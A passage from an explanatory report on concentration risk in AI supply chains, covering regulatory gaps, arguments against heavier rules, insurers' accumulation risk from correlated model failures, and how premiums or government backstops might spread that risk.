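| FSB | Nobody | Nothing compulsory | No |

The regimes that assess whether a service would survive a failure don't yet apply directly to specialist AI developers, and the one that does apply to them mostly covers other matters. The financial rules also don't help a hospital find out where its model runs.

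Another weakness of rules that apply only to users is that they assume a firm knows about the risks it takes and can control them, as Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*. With AI, the developer has much of that knowledge, and some risks appear only when several companies' products interact. The researchers want regulation to cover the whole supply chain. Microsoft funded their research, but that is not much reason to distrust their conclusion, since it would mean more duties for companies like Microsoft.

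### The case against heavier regulation

The FCA has declined to write special rules for AI, arguing that detailed rules can't keep up with a technology that changes within months. If a regulator had specified a backup model in 2024, banks might now be required to keep an obsolete one. This is a good reason to require a result, such as restoring a service within six hours, and let firms choose how to achieve it.

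The danger may also not be urgent yet. Breeden wrote in April 2026 that financial firms had not adopted advanced AI in ways that threatened the whole system, though the risk could grow rapidly. *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, cites survey results from the Financial Times showing that 80% of British firms surveyed use AI agents but only 2% give them a high degree of autonomy. Wraight reports that firms rate only 7% of their AI systems as highly material, down from 16% in 2024. However, the number of highly material systems has risen because firms now use far more AI. Also, only about 100 firms answered every question.

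Regulation could even increase concentration. Suppose that meeting a new rule costs any provider £5 million a year. That is 0.05% of revenue for a company with sales of £10 billion, but 10% for one with sales of £50 million. The smaller company might leave the market, and its customers would move to the larger one. British regulators are also deciding who should pay for their oversight of cloud providers. They are taking comments until 19 January 2027, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026).

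Buyers might also treat designation as an endorsement and move to designated suppliers. Officials try to prevent this by saying that designation isn't authorisation. International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services* notes that firms remain responsible for their own checks and contingency plans. A standard test could have a similar effect if every provider trained its models to pass it in the same way, leaving them all with the same blind spots.

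The technology industry's trade body, techUK, argues that British finance doesn't need to own its technology as long as firms have control and a choice of suppliers. Its members have an interest in keeping the market open to them. Even so, British ownership would not make a model safer if every bank used it.

These arguments are strongest against rules that tell organisations which models to use. Such rules could force a hospital to accept more errors every day in exchange for protection it seldom needs, and Kleinberg and Raghavan's result doesn't justify them when the shared system is much better than the alternatives. The arguments are weaker against requiring the largest providers to disclose shared dependencies to a regulator and take part in exercises. Customers can't get that information themselves, and a size threshold would spare small providers the cost.

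### When one flaw produces thousands of claims

Insurers have a financial reason to care about correlated failure. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 clinics against AI errors, and each has a 1% chance of making a £1 million claim in any year. Claims will average £10 million a year. If they are independent, the total will exceed £20 million less than once in 500 years.

Now suppose that every claim comes from a flaw in one model that all the clinics use. The insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100, and £1 billion in the other. The average is still £10 million a year, but an insurer that had collected £12 million in premiums could go bankrupt. This is accumulation risk, the chance that one event leads to claims on many policies at once.

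*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways AI could cause correlated losses. Three companies supply more than 80% of the foundation models in use, and three cloud companies provide about 60% of the computing behind AI agents. A popular application could contain a security hole, like the one researchers found in Salesforce's Agentforce. Agents from different companies could also react to one another in ways nobody intended, as trading programs have done in sudden market crashes. Even without a technical fault, one court ruling could make thousands of businesses liable for something their agents already do.

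Insurers currently limit this risk mainly by excluding some events, such as a large outage at a model provider, and by capping what a policy pays, usually in the tens of millions of dollars. Both leave losses with the customer. A hospital could therefore be insured against a mistake by its own AI but not against a failure that affects every hospital's AI at once.

Many other policies neither mention AI nor exclude it. Insurers call this silent coverage, and Trout and colleagues believe that it accounts for most of insurers' exposure to AI agents. The insurer hasn't charged for the risk, and the customer can't be sure of being paid. A hospital should ask its insurer in writing whether each of the four kinds of failure would be covered, and whether that would change if thousands of others claimed at the same time. Even a generous policy only pays money, often months later, so it can't replace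 a backup.

### Why a second vendor may not spread the risk

An insurer might try to reduce accumulation by having half the clinics it covers use one model and half another. This helps if a flaw affects only one vendor, but not if a court ruling changes the law, one trick gets past every model's safeguards, or both vendors use the same cloud company or protocol for connecting agents to other software.

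Suppose each of the 1,000 clinics still has a 1% chance of a £1 million claim, and 40% of that chance comes from flaws that affect both vendors:

| Loss in a year | All clinics use one vendor | Half use each vendor |
|---|---|---|
| £1 billion | 1% | 0.4% |
| £500 million | 0% | 1.2% |
| Average a year | £10 million | £10 million |

Splitting the clinics makes the worst loss rarer, but that loss still has a 0.4% chance of happening each year, or one year in 250. Insurers often use a one-in-250-year loss to decide how much money to hold, so an insurer using that measure would hold as much as it did before the split.

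Trout and colleagues give some reasons for optimism. Each provider runs several families of models with different weaknesses. Developers also replace AI software so quickly that claims from a hidden flaw have less time to build up than asbestos claims did. Attacks that work on every model have so far been demonstrations that caused no major loss. They also say that most application developers keep a backup from another provider ready. That is less reassuring, because if customers all switch at once, the backup may have room for only a small part of their work.

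### Could insurers correct the incentive?

An insurer could charge a clinic more for using the most common model, or less for having a tested backup from a provider that shares little with the main one. The clinic would then pay for part of the risk its choice creates for others. Insurers have improved safety before. In 1894 they backed the founding of Underwriters Laboratories, which tested electrical products for fire risk.

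To set such prices, insurers would need to know how many customers depend on each model, cloud company and data source. Trout and colleagues report that nobody tracks this systematically, and they propose a shared database of AI incidents and detailed disaster scenarios with estimated losses. The lead author works for a company that insures AI and would benefit from a larger market, but the database would also help planners estimate J. Insurers may resist sharing information that helps them compete, and some have helped customers hide damaging information to protect them from lawsuits, so governments would probably have to require reports of the most serious incidents.

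Insurers are themselves starting to use the same models. In *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling*, Blier-Wong (2026) warns that when insurers reuse models, they come to depend on shared predictions and providers. Several insurers might then underestimate the same risk. An outage could also bring them thousands of claims on the day it disables their own claims software.

After one very large loss, insurers might stop offering AI cover, as many did with terrorism cover after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Trout and colleagues suggest that, in the worst case, a disaster with $100 billion of direct damage could cost the economy trillions if it caused a slowdown and insurers withdrew. The US government has shared the cost of large terrorism losses since 2002, and a similar promise could keep AI cover available. A flat charge for that promise would subsidise users who choose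 the most popular model, so the charge should be higher for models on which more organisations depend.
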